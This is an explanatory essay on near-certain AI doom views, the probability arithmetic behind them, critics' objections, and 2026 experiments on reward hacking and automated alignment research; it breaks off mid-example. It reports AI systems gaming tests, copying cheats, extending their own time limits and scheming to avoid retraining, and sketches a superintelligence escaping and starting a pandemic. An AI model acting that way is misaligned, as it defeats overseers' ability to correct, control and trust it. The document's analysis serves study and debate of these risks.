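# Near-certain AI doom and whether anything can still change the outcome

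## What do near-certain doom views say, and who holds them?

A near-certain doom view is the belief that advanced artificial intelligence will, with a probability of roughly 90% or more, kill humanity or permanently take away its control over the future. Some people hold this view outright, while others hold it only for the case where somebody builds an AI far smarter than humans using the methods companies use now. The best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Nate Soares, its president. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presented the case to general readers.

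Until recently, this was a debate among specialists. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", and the post soon had more than 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that millions of people then learned that AI researchers routinely put a percentage on the chance of human extinction. These percentages are often not comparable because they are based on different definitions of doom, time periods, and conditions.

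### Superintelligence, alignment and the probability of doom

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans in all the abilities that matter for power, including science, strategy and persuasion. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines it similarly, naming economic, scientific and military capacities. Nobody has built such a system yet. The word "intelligence" can mislead here. Bateman and Soares (2025), in the podcast interview *Will AI Kill Us All?*, discuss two of its meanings: whatever separates nerds from jocks, and whatever separates humans from mice. Soares worries about machines that outdo people in the second sense, the ability that took humans from the savanna to nuclear weapons with hardly any tools to start from.

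Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend. Soares describes it as aiming. In his view, an AI that wants good things of its own accord would count as aligned, and one that defers to people might too. Engineers today run a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers to fit data, rather than writing such aims into a system line by line. They understand this process much better than the system it produces. MIRI uses "present methods" to mean both the process and this lack of understanding.

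A person's "p(doom)", or probability of doom, is how likely they think it is that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

A probability of doom is a degree of belief rather than a frequency, since nobody has a record of past civilisations that built superintelligence. Shapira, in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, defends giving such numbers by comparing the practice to prediction markets, where people bet on unprecedented events and some are demonstrably good at it. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, gives a number himself but told CNN that anybody who does so is "just making a wild guess". Shapira's comparison shows that the practice makes sense,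 but it is weaker evidence that anyone is good at predicting AI doom, because forecasters earn their records on questions that resolve, and this one never has.

Differences between near-certain views are easier to see when the probabilities are also written as odds. Someone who puts doom at 95% gives humanity a chance of survival equal to that of drawing the only white marble from a bag that also holds nineteen black ones. That chance is 1 in 20, and the odds, which compare white marbles with black ones, are 1 to 19. Doom estimates of 99.5% and 99.99% differ by less than half a percentage point, but they put the odds of survival at 1 to 199 and 1 to 9,999, about a fiftyfold difference.

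### Three claims that people run together

People who hear that "AI will almost certainly kill us" may take it in any of these ways:

- The conditional claim: if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, doom is nearly certain.
- The overall claim: doom is nearly certain all things considered, after allowing for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, that methods improve in time, or that the whole argument is mistaken.
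- The fatalist claim: doom is certain, and nothing anyone does can change that.

The conditional claim and the overall claim are both near-certain doom views. The fatalist claim is a good deal stronger than either. A sum shows how they come apart. Let "built" mean that somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Then

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built).

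Suppose Ana thinks that superintelligence, if someone builds it with present methods, has a 95% chance of killing everyone. She also thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will prevent anyone from building it that way this century. If we assume for simplicity that AI would pose no danger in that case, her overall probability of doom by 2100 is 0.6 × 0.95, or 57%. Ana accepts the conditional claim but rejects the overall claim, because 57% is well below 90%. She also rejects the fatalist claim, because a campaign that raised the chance of prevention from 40% to 50% would lower her probability of doom to 47.5%.

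The blog post *In partial defence of p(doom)* puts the probability of doom at about 80%. Most of the other 20% is the chance that the US government prevents anyone on the planet from creating superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, and a little is the chance that the blogger is completely wrong. If government action accounts for, say, 17 of those 20 points, the probability of doom without it is 80 out of 83, or about 96%. So someone whose overall estimate falls short of near certainty can still believe that doom is nearly certain unless a government steps in. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), a philosophy paper, applies this approach systematically by classifying the ways humanity might survive and using them to make rough estimates of the probability of doom.

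Advice to keep the numbers separate has also come from within the community that popularized p(doom). *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a forum post, recommends giving one figure for doom if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques and another for doom all things considered, because the difficulty of the technical problem and the competence of humanity's response are different questions. One commenter objected that techniques will have changed by the time developers can build superintelligence, so the conditional figure might badly overstate the real danger, and people would still quote it as a forecast. That worry is fair, and it's a reason to treat "with present methods" as a substantial condition whenever the phrase appears.

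Another commenter on the post believes that robust alignment of superintelligence is impossible in principle, but still treats fatalism as depending on how much human-level AI will cost to build, which is an open question. If it needs computing power far beyond today's largest systems, a permanent worldwide halt could work. If a training run costing under $50 million would be enough, and the key ideas fit into a few papers, then perhaps no policy could prevent it.

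### Where Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI stand

All three have consistently asserted the conditional claim. The book's thesis is that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Soares repeated the claim in October 2025 in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), where he called building superintelligence that way anytime soon "a death sentence". Yudkowsky restated it for "black-box" superintelligence at a panel in January 2026, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026).

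MIRI's institutional wording is milder than the book's title. *The Problem* calls human extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with present methods, and in a May 2026 post MIRI (2026) called catastrophe the "most likely outcome". Neither phrase comes with a number, and "most likely" could mean a probability well below 90%. MIRI also explicitly rejects fatalism in *The Problem*, which includes among its key points that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert catastrophe.

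*AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that Soares told The Times in August 2025 that the probability of human extinction was "at least 95%" if current trends continue. He compared the situation to driving toward a cliff at 100 km/h. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that an interviewer asked him in October 2026 whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years. Soares answered that it looked to him like more than 50% "that we don't have a decade". This later estimate covers a specific period, which the first did not, and he did not make it conditional on current trends continuing.

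A ten-year forecast has to allow for the chance that superintelligence takes longer to arrive or that somebody stops it. The 95% doesn't allow for either, so the two statements don't show that he became more hopeful. They also don't show whether he accepts the overall claim, because "more than 50%" echoes the interviewer's question and sets only a minimum. He does reject the fatalist claim, saying in the same interview, "I don't think it's inevitable." A year earlier, he cited the international ban on ozone-destroying chemicals to Bateman as a model for what governments could do, then added, "I'm not here saying we're going to die."

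Yudkowsky is harder to classify. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, opens with the reporter recalling their first meeting, when Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. The profile gives no condition for this estimate, and the only time limit is the one implied by a human lifespan. The profile also quotes his 2022 post about "death with dignity", which said that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment or even try very hard. Taken at face value, both statements make the overall claim. The reporter took the post as an announcement that Yudkowsky would stop fighting a losing battle and help people accept their fate.

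Yudkowsky himself says, in the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, that the 2022 post was about fighting to improve the odds and never gave an absolute number. He also wants people to stop trading such numbers, and later told the profile's reporter, "Stop making up these numbers." He argues that people with the same figure can have wildly different pictures of how the world works, and that most have no training in calibration, the skill of matching stated confidence to how often one turns out to be right. If there must be a number, he wants it to be "action-conditional doom", which depends on what people do. He prefers to ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction, a question he would have little reason to ask if he thought every policy useless.

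Outside MIRI, Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, at 99.99%. Axios gives no deadline or condition for the figure, so readers can't tell from the number alone which claim he is making. Nothing cited here shows that the others are fatalists, and there may be too little detail to say whether Yampolskiy is one.

### Lower estimates from people who are also worried

Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he personally thinks the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" is above 10%, and he says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), citing the BBC, reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but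 worried that the technology might soon begin to improve itself.

Hubinger's figure and Soares's latest one are the most directly comparable, because both date from the autumn of 2026 and give an unconditional probability that humanity ends within ten years. Both are lower bounds, "above 10%" and "more than 50%", so they don't strictly contradict each other. But the two surely disagree, since hardly anyone who believed 60% would say "above 10%".

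Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, says he agrees with Yudkowsky on just about everything of importance, but he puts the probability of doom by 2050 at 50% rather than near certainty. He defines doom as the permanent loss of more than 99% of the value the future could have held, which is broader than extinction. He doesn't claim the figure is precise. He would readily move it by tens of percentage points, regards a guest's 12% as sane, and says he settled on 50% partly to distance himself from people who say 0.01%.

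Other well-known estimates are lower and less precisely defined. Elon Musk has said around 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Hinton usually gives 10% to 20%, but *The Problem* quotes him once giving 10% within 20 years and another time giving more than 50%, with no deadline.

Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board in September 2026. That week he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He gave no probability of doom. His warning is close to MIRI's conditional claim, though more cautious about the death toll, and he is a director of a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Much of the disagreement between the camps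 must therefore be about whether better alignment will arrive in time and whether anyone will wait for it.

For some purposes, the difference between a 10% and a 99% chance of doom hardly matters. Soares told Bateman that if a bridge had a 25% chance of collapsing, a city would close it and build a better one. An engineer who put the chance at 95% would give the same advice. The difference matters more when people ask what their own work could achieve. At 25%, failure is a danger to avoid. At Yudkowsky's old figure of 99.5%, failure is the expected outcome and a lifetime of effort might barely change the odds, which raises the question of whether there is anything left to decide.

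## Why do they think failure is nearly certain, and is that confidence justified?

The case for near-certain doom is that aligning a superintelligence is hard, nobody knows how to do it, and companies are rushing to build one anyway. Difficulty or haste alone would not make disaster nearly certain. Scientists have solved very hard problems when they had decades to work on them, and rushed attempts at something easy often turn out fine.

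MIRI set out the main steps of the argument in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares argued for them at length in their 2025 book. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the policy site Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, which summarizes the argument and lists places where it might fail.

### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the claim that AI will keep improving after it reaches human ability. MIRI points to the board game Go, where computer programs took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Hardware is another reason. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. A company can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas evolution could only enlarge the human brain as far as the birth canal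 allowed. An AI that can do AI research might also speed up its own improvement. This part of the argument mainly explains the urgency, because rapid improvement leaves people little time to study a system before they lose the ability to stop it.

People who share many of MIRI's worries disagree about how quickly AI will reach superintelligence. In the comments on the online version of MIRI's document, one person objected to a line saying that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. AI didn't progress that quickly in chess, mathematics or writing code. Another commenter defended the general point but admitted that the line was hyperbolic. One participant estimated that three years of near-human AI before superintelligence would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

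Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a superintelligence will pursue goals in the sense that a chess program tries to win. The program defends its pieces and lays traps, whether or not it feels anything. They think training naturally produces this behavior, because the habits that reliably lead to success are those of something trying to succeed. Companies also want agents that can finish long projects without supervision. Goal pursuit adds to the difficulty because a system that is good at getting around obstacles may treat human correction as one of them.

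Developers can't simply pick an AI's goals, because training selects for behaviour. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, quotes an example from the book's online supplement about an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might come to prefer red barns, or it might prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so training can't favour the one the owner had in mind. The differences would matter only if the AI later became much more capable and found better ways to get what it wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children, and produced people who love ice cream.

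Human feedback doesn't remove this problem, according to Harms, because it rewards whatever the people giving it happen to like. If slaveholders had trained an AI on their own approval, it would have learned to argue for slavery. This is the core of the claim about difficulty, and it applies even if nobody is in a hurry.

The argument then holds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. MIRI thinks most of the goals it could have would be very bad for humans, and warns that not knowing its goals doesn't make a good result as likely as a bad one. The AI could kill people without hating them, because almost any large project takes energy and materials that people also need, and because people might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity in such a conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. If mistakes would be lethal, the problem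 is also harder to solve, because engineers lose the margin for error they usually rely on.

For the same reason, the first critical attempt has to succeed. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave nobody alive to learn. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, whose faults may appear only once it is out of reach. They also compare it to running a nuclear reactor, where a chain reaction can grow faster than the operators can respond, and to computer security, where an intelligent opponent looks for any weakness the designers missed. With superintelligence, that opponent could be the system itself. This step in the argument concerns how hard the task is, but haste makes the task harder by cutting short whatever testing people can do safely.

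One commenter on *The Problem* compared the situation to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot from a baby dragon. But whether it grows up in a day or a decade, the dragon will eventually be strong enough to burn the city down, and what they learned from the baby will then have to work the first time.

Another commenter agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that moment, but saw no reason to think failure was likely, because a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. The dragon's defender replied with made-up numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between an AI that can't kill its makers and one that can. Even if careful observers do an excellent job, seeing early signs of twelve changes and correctly imagining another six, nobody will have prepared for the remaining six.

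These analogies show a gap between safe tests and real use, but they can't show how wide it is. The objector thought the gap was most frightening if the AI is working against its testers, because such an AI would behave well in tests and badly afterward. If the AI isn't working against them, ordinary experience with weaker systems should count for quite a lot.

Only the competition step is purely about haste. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe a race in which each developer would gain enormously by winning but bears only part of the risk it creates. A developer that stops on its own leaves the race to its rivals. Harms adds that if safety measures take time or money, companies may never adopt them, so even a working alignment method might not save anyone.

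Haste is also why the book's thesis is about "current techniques" and "present understanding". MIRI doesn't hold that alignment is impossible. It wants the world to wait at least until scientists agree that they can build superintelligence without destroying humanity. How long that would take is unclear. The dragon's defender doubted that two extra years would be enough for Anthropic to get it right.

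### Many ways to fail

Soares thinks many things would have to go right for humanity to survive AI. He considers this the reverse of how people often picture AI doom, as an outcome that requires a long series of unlikely events. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, posted as So8res (2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90% and wrote that ruin fills most of the space of possible outcomes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board.)

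Soares names a technical, an organisational and a global condition for survival. Researchers have to solve alignment, the organisation that builds the AI has to be able to handle it safely, and somebody needs a strategy for using it that prevents global destruction. If each condition independently had a 50% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all three would be one in eight, which puts the probability of doom at 87.5%. His estimate leaves out deliberate misuse, which would add to the risk.

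MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) applies similar reasoning to whether AI could quickly outperform humans. AI might do so through speed or through greater mathematical ability, and MIRI thinks each of several such advantages would be enough on its own, so showing that one is smaller than expected does little to weaken the argument.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

Critics can use the same kind of arithmetic to reach the opposite conclusion. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, whose review of the book Harms answered point by point, listed five things that could prevent doom and estimated how likely each was to work if the earlier ones failed:

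- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training produces AI that is safe enough
- a 70% chance that better alignment methods work if ordinary training doesn't
- a 60% chance that people shut AI down after a frightening near miss
- a 20% chance that the AI couldn't kill or disempower everyone even if it tried

Doom requires all five to fail, so its probability is

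0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%.

The blogger considers even that figure insanely high for a risk of this kind, and adds about 8% for people misusing AI. But it is far from near certainty. Even someone who gave each of the five only a 10% chance of working would put the chance of all five failing at 59%.

Yudkowsky named this sort of calculation the multiple stage fallacy long before the review appeared. Harms reports that Yudkowsky thinks it involves three errors. People don't change their minds enough after imagining that an early stage has gone wrong. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also tend to give every stage a moderate probability, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

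An example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose Ben thinks AI safety is equally likely to be an easy problem or a hard one, and that there are four safeguards. Each safeguard has a 90% chance of working if the problem is easy and a 5% chance if it is hard. Before he knows which it is, Ben gives each safeguard a 47.5% chance of working and a 52.5% chance of failing. If he multiplies the four failure probabilities together, he gets a probability of doom of about 8%.

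The correct probability of doom is about 41%, five times what Ben got by multiplying his starting estimates. If the first safeguard failed, that would be strong evidence that the problem is hard, raising the probability that it is hard from 50% to about 90%. The second safeguard's chance of working would then fall to about 13%, and the later ones would be even less likely to work.

The Bulldog had anticipated this charge. He said he was explicitly supposing at each stage that the earlier ones had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting how many things an argument needs to be true. Harms answered that saying so is not enough. In the stage about better alignment methods, for instance, the Bulldog listed the ability to shape an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards desired behaviour. But by that stage he was already supposing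 that ordinary training of this kind had failed. Harms thought it would be more natural to merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success, which at least shows how strong the claim is.

One can go further and combine everything that might save humanity after somebody builds superintelligence into a single estimate. On the Bulldog's own numbers, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of those four safeguards works. Someone who finds the separate estimates of 70%, 70%, 60% and 20% reasonable might hesitate to say "97%" if asked directly for the combined chance.

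Multiplying probabilities can also inflate the danger, as Harms shows with a deliberately silly example. Suppose humanity has to survive superintelligence every year for a century, starting in 2026, and someone with no particular knowledge of any year gives each a 99% chance of survival. The resulting probability of doom is 63%, almost entirely because they divided the century into a hundred stages.

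Yudkowsky's complaint is a good reason to distrust the 2.6% estimate, but it doesn't justify one of 99%. Ben's probability of doom would stay below 50% even if he reasoned perfectly about how the failures are related, because he started out thinking that the problem might be easy. To reach 99%, he would have to start out nearly sure that it was hard, and be more pessimistic about what the safeguards could do in that case. Instead of the five stages, Harms would ask only whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether things will be fine if they do. That avoids the fallacy but gives readers less to check.

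### Four layers of safety

*AI Survival Stories* offers a more neutral way to work out what near certainty requires. The three philosophers describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough for humanity to survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it that powerful.
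- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: such AI exists and has dangerous goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

The probability of doom is the chance that the first of the four layers fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. The percentages below show how likely each layer is to work if the earlier ones fail. Most of the rows come from the paper. The last two are worked out backwards from the view that doom is nearly certain, assuming for simplicity that the layers are equally weak.

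| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Probability of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |
| 90% doom | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 90% |
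| 99% doom | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99% |

If four layers are equally likely to fail, a 99% probability of doom requires each to fail with a probability of about 99.75% (0.9975⁴ ≈ 0.99), which leaves each about a 1 in 400 chance of working. Even if the layers differ, none can have more than a 1% chance of working, however hopeless the others are. Someone who gives a lasting ban a 5% chance can't consistently put doom above 95%.

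The philosophers mainly want to show that the strong optimist is wrong and that the probability of doom is at least 5%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves humanity, which is generous. To keep the probability of doom under 5%, the chance of surviving through alignment or oversight if neither plateau saves us would still have to be above 75%. Nothing in their paper supports a 99% probability of doom, and their pessimist only gets to 66%.

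They give reasons to expect each layer to fail. Even if superintelligence turned out to be impossible, millions of human-level AIs in charge of factories and weapons might be dangerous enough. A ban would have to hold despite the temptation to cheat. Alignment would have to overcome conflicts over resources and control. Oversight would have to work for a very long time, and if it had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have about a 63% chance of failing within a thousand years and about 95% within three thousand.

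That last consideration depends on the paper's time frame of a few thousand years. Soares's figure of more than 90% was for our lifetimes, so small risks that build up over millennia do little to support it. A ban that collapsed after a century would be a failure over the paper's time frame, even though it would have succeeded for anyone alive today.

In this framework, the conditional claim from the previous section is easier to defend than the overall claim. If somebody has built superintelligence, both plateaus have already failed. The probability of doom is then 99% if alignment and oversight each have about a 99.5% chance of failing. That still gives alignment and oversight very little chance of working, but the conditional claim doesn't depend on whether governments will act.

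Soares's narrow path is also compatible with four separate chances of survival, because each layer may need several things to go right. If every layer has three requirements, each with a 30% chance, then each layer has a 2.7% chance of working, and the overall probability of doom is about 90%. Someone could therefore reach near certainty without giving any single requirement a very low probability. But this is also the multiple stage fallacy in reverse, since a pessimist can always divide a layer into more requirements, just as an optimist can always add another safeguard.

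Harms gives a different explanation for the confidence at MIRI, which he attributes to many years of looking for solutions and finding none. He says that a non-expert who finished the book as pessimistic as its authors would be making a mistake. That seems right, and it is a significant concession. Years of failure by capable people are real evidence that alignment is hard. They are weaker evidence about what a much larger field could do with better tools, and very weak evidence about whether governments will agree to a ban. The case for expecting each layer to fail is much stronger than the case for putting the odds at hundreds to one.

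### What critics dispute

Kraus thinks the book doesn't settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds superintelligence. Doubts about the first two count against the conditional claim. The third mostly concerns the overall claim, because the world might change course before it is too late.

Kraus objects that the book relies too heavily on analogies to argue that alignment is difficult. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it, check its progress and design new tests, but AI companies have many. Harms agrees that this difference is important, but replies that developers can only train an AI for situations they think of in advance, just as evolution had no way to prepare humans for contraception. His example is a digital copy of a person that rewrites itself to want nothing but more accounting work.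 Hardly anything in an AI's training would prepare it to decide how to treat such a being, and a future full of new technology would contain many cases like that.

Kraus's most important reason for optimism is that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans can't tell which proposed solutions are right. Yudkowsky has pointed out that people spent a decade unable to decide whether he or Paul Christiano was right about alignment, even though both were honest humans. Checking the work of an AI that might be lying should be even harder.

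This reply assumes that the help has to come as one complete solution from a very capable system. A weaker AI might do a lot of useful work in pieces that people can check. Harms answers that alignment resembles computer security, where verifying 90% of a program doesn't make it 90% safe. He may be right about the final design, but better experiments and tests would raise the chances of producing a safe one, and it is hard to see why the increase would be negligible.

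Whether a misaligned AI would win depends on how much intelligence can achieve without other resources. In a story in the book, a superhuman AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus notes that better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each of these steps harder. Cheap AI systems could monitor the more powerful ones, and new weapons might take many slow experiments to develop. There could also be billions of other capable AIs by then, some of which might side with humans.

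Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn much more than humans from the same data and to need fewer experiments. They think the other AIs might cooperate with each other and leave humans out, since nobody would know how to align those either. Harms adds that software can copy itself around the world almost instantly, earn money and operate machines. He thinks an AI wouldn't need to fight if it could persuade people to hand over control or outcompete them in the economy. These replies are stronger than Kraus's objections as long as the AI is far beyond human ability, but the obstacles Kraus describes could matter a great deal for an AI only somewhat more capable than people.

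People in Sable's world also do strangely little about AI. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful rules. Spies who detect its cyberattacks always blame human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible because AI approaching that level would cause visible disruption and public alarm.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks. Harms thinks that if AI helped somebody make a biological weapon, governments would more likely ban civilian research and spend heavily on their own secret projects than stop altogether. For a warning to save anyone, he says, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and then keep the technology banned. This is a fair warning against optimism, but because it multiplies five stages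 together, it is open to the objection he makes to the Bulldog.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that a more general habit of thought may be behind extreme pessimism. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat any force greater than zero as if it were unlimited. They reason, for example, that any pressure to build AI agents will produce extremely capable ones almost at once, or that a regulation is worthless if it can't stop every dangerous project. In reality, the outcome depends on how large these forces are. Grace calls her suspicion a "weak guess" and says that it may be unfair.

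History gives her some support, because people don't always develop a technology quickly even when they have a strong reason to. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease kept killing half a million people a year worldwide.

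Someone who thinks doom is nearly certain can accept all this and still hold the conditional claim, because an AI would only have to be stronger than humanity, not infinitely strong. Grace's point weakens confidence about haste more, since nobody has measured well how strong commercial pressure is, how fast self-improvement would be, or how much regulation would help. It also helps explain how a person could reach 99% by rounding several large risks up to certainties. If some of that rounding is a mistake, the estimate may be far too high, which would also change how much good a given effort can do.

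### Technical evidence from 2026

Current AI already misbehaves in ways that fit parts of the argument. Harms cites Sakana's AI research system, which altered its environment to give itself more time, and cases in which Anthropic's model Claude schemed to avoid training that would change it. None of these cases involved an attempt to take over anything. More recent experiments show more clearly how such behaviour arises and how well people can correct it.

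*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up cheating from each other. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, so no correct program could pass, and forbade them from working around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem, while a cheating agent would write code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. He ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

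Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone, but 94% did when they could see a teammate's cheat that the automatic checker had accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that saw those cheats still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions and one planted agent that cheated in every round. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

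This supports the claim that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another. The models and the rule stayed the same, but changing what the agents could see changed what most of them did. Companies may rely on many AIs to check one another, and checkers that fail for the same reason offer much less protection than the same number of independent checkers would. In the four-layer model, the same failure would get through every layer.

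But this was a limited kind of cheating. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and a single OpenAI model supplied about four fifths of the agents. The cheating didn't require long-term goals or a desire for power. Warnings from honest agents reduced the spread, from 30% to 12% in the large networks, and all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem.

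One model, Claude Opus 5.5, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time instead of copying the cheat. So current methods can produce an AI that doesn't copy cheats in this situation, although Vaid notes that in a different study an earlier Claude model copied them far more often than an OpenAI model did. Neither result shows what a superintelligence would do if it could gain much more by breaking a rule and could expect to get away with it.

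On the other side, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI can help with alignment, as Kraus hoped. The study used Claude Opus 4.8 to run teams of automated researchers, which read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and built on each other's results. They targeted ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and power seeking.

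The best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement also appeared on a test the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared these methods with ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. On all seven failures for which the humans had proposed something, the automated researchers beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favors the automated methods, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the winning automated method was the best of roughly 150.

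A smaller experiment is closer to the situation that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt scored 65% on a set of simulated conversations designed to bring out the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So a weaker AI can help align a stronger one, at least when the difference between them is small and people already know how to measure the failures.

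The automated researchers were useful without being superintelligent, which undercuts the strongest version of the claim that AI can't help until it is too dangerous to use. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance, but a monitor caught those attempts and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues point out that these systems didn't try very hard to hide their cheating, and that a more determined system might tamper with the scoring.

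The experiment also did not test the hardest part of the argument. Benchmarks showed which methods worked, so nobody had to judge an unfamiliar theory of alignment or trust an AI's account of it. Chen and colleagues expect some dangerous failures to have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor to notice in weaker models. They also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because the worst failures may show up only in long runs that are expensive to repeat. Nobody can test a method against an actual takeover and try again if it fails.

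## Does a very high probability of doom mean the outcome is already settled?

A 95% probability of doom is an estimate of how likely the outcome is, and it doesn't show how much the outcome depends on what people do.

An outcome can be very likely and still be preventable. If somebody leaves a bath running, it will almost certainly overflow, but anyone in the house can prevent that by turning off the tap. By contrast, an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, has only a 50% chance of decaying within about 12 years, and nothing people do will change that chance.

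Dependence can also have a number:

difference made = P(survival with the action) − P(survival without it).

If "survival" means a dry floor, turning off the tap might raise the chance of survival from 1% to 99%. In the atom's case, no action changes the chance. A high probability of doom leaves room for a large improvement in the chance of survival, but it doesn't show that anyone can bring that improvement about.

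People who expect doom sometimes draw this distinction themselves. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, a 2025 forum post, a writer called Ruby compares the world's situation to a loved one's terminal illness, where no known treatment works and survival would be a surprise, but a heroic effort might turn up an experimental treatment. In a footnote, Ruby distinguishes being "doomed unless we do something" from a doom that nobody can do anything about. Ruby thinks that doom, particularly the hopeless kind, is in theory a reason to give more weight to enjoying the present and less to working for the future.

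In his talk *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI sorts possible worlds only by whether people's actions can change the outcome. "Bumper" worlds stay safe whatever people do, "waterfall" worlds are lost whatever they do, and in "tightrope" worlds survival depends on how well people act. He advises people working on these risks to mostly assume they are in a tightrope world. The advice holds even if such a world isn't very likely, because their work can't change the result in the others.

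Two people can agree that the probability of doom is 95% and disagree completely about which world they are in. Suppose Carla and Dev both think that in a tightrope world, humanity will fall if it carries on as it is but would cross safely if everyone did their best.

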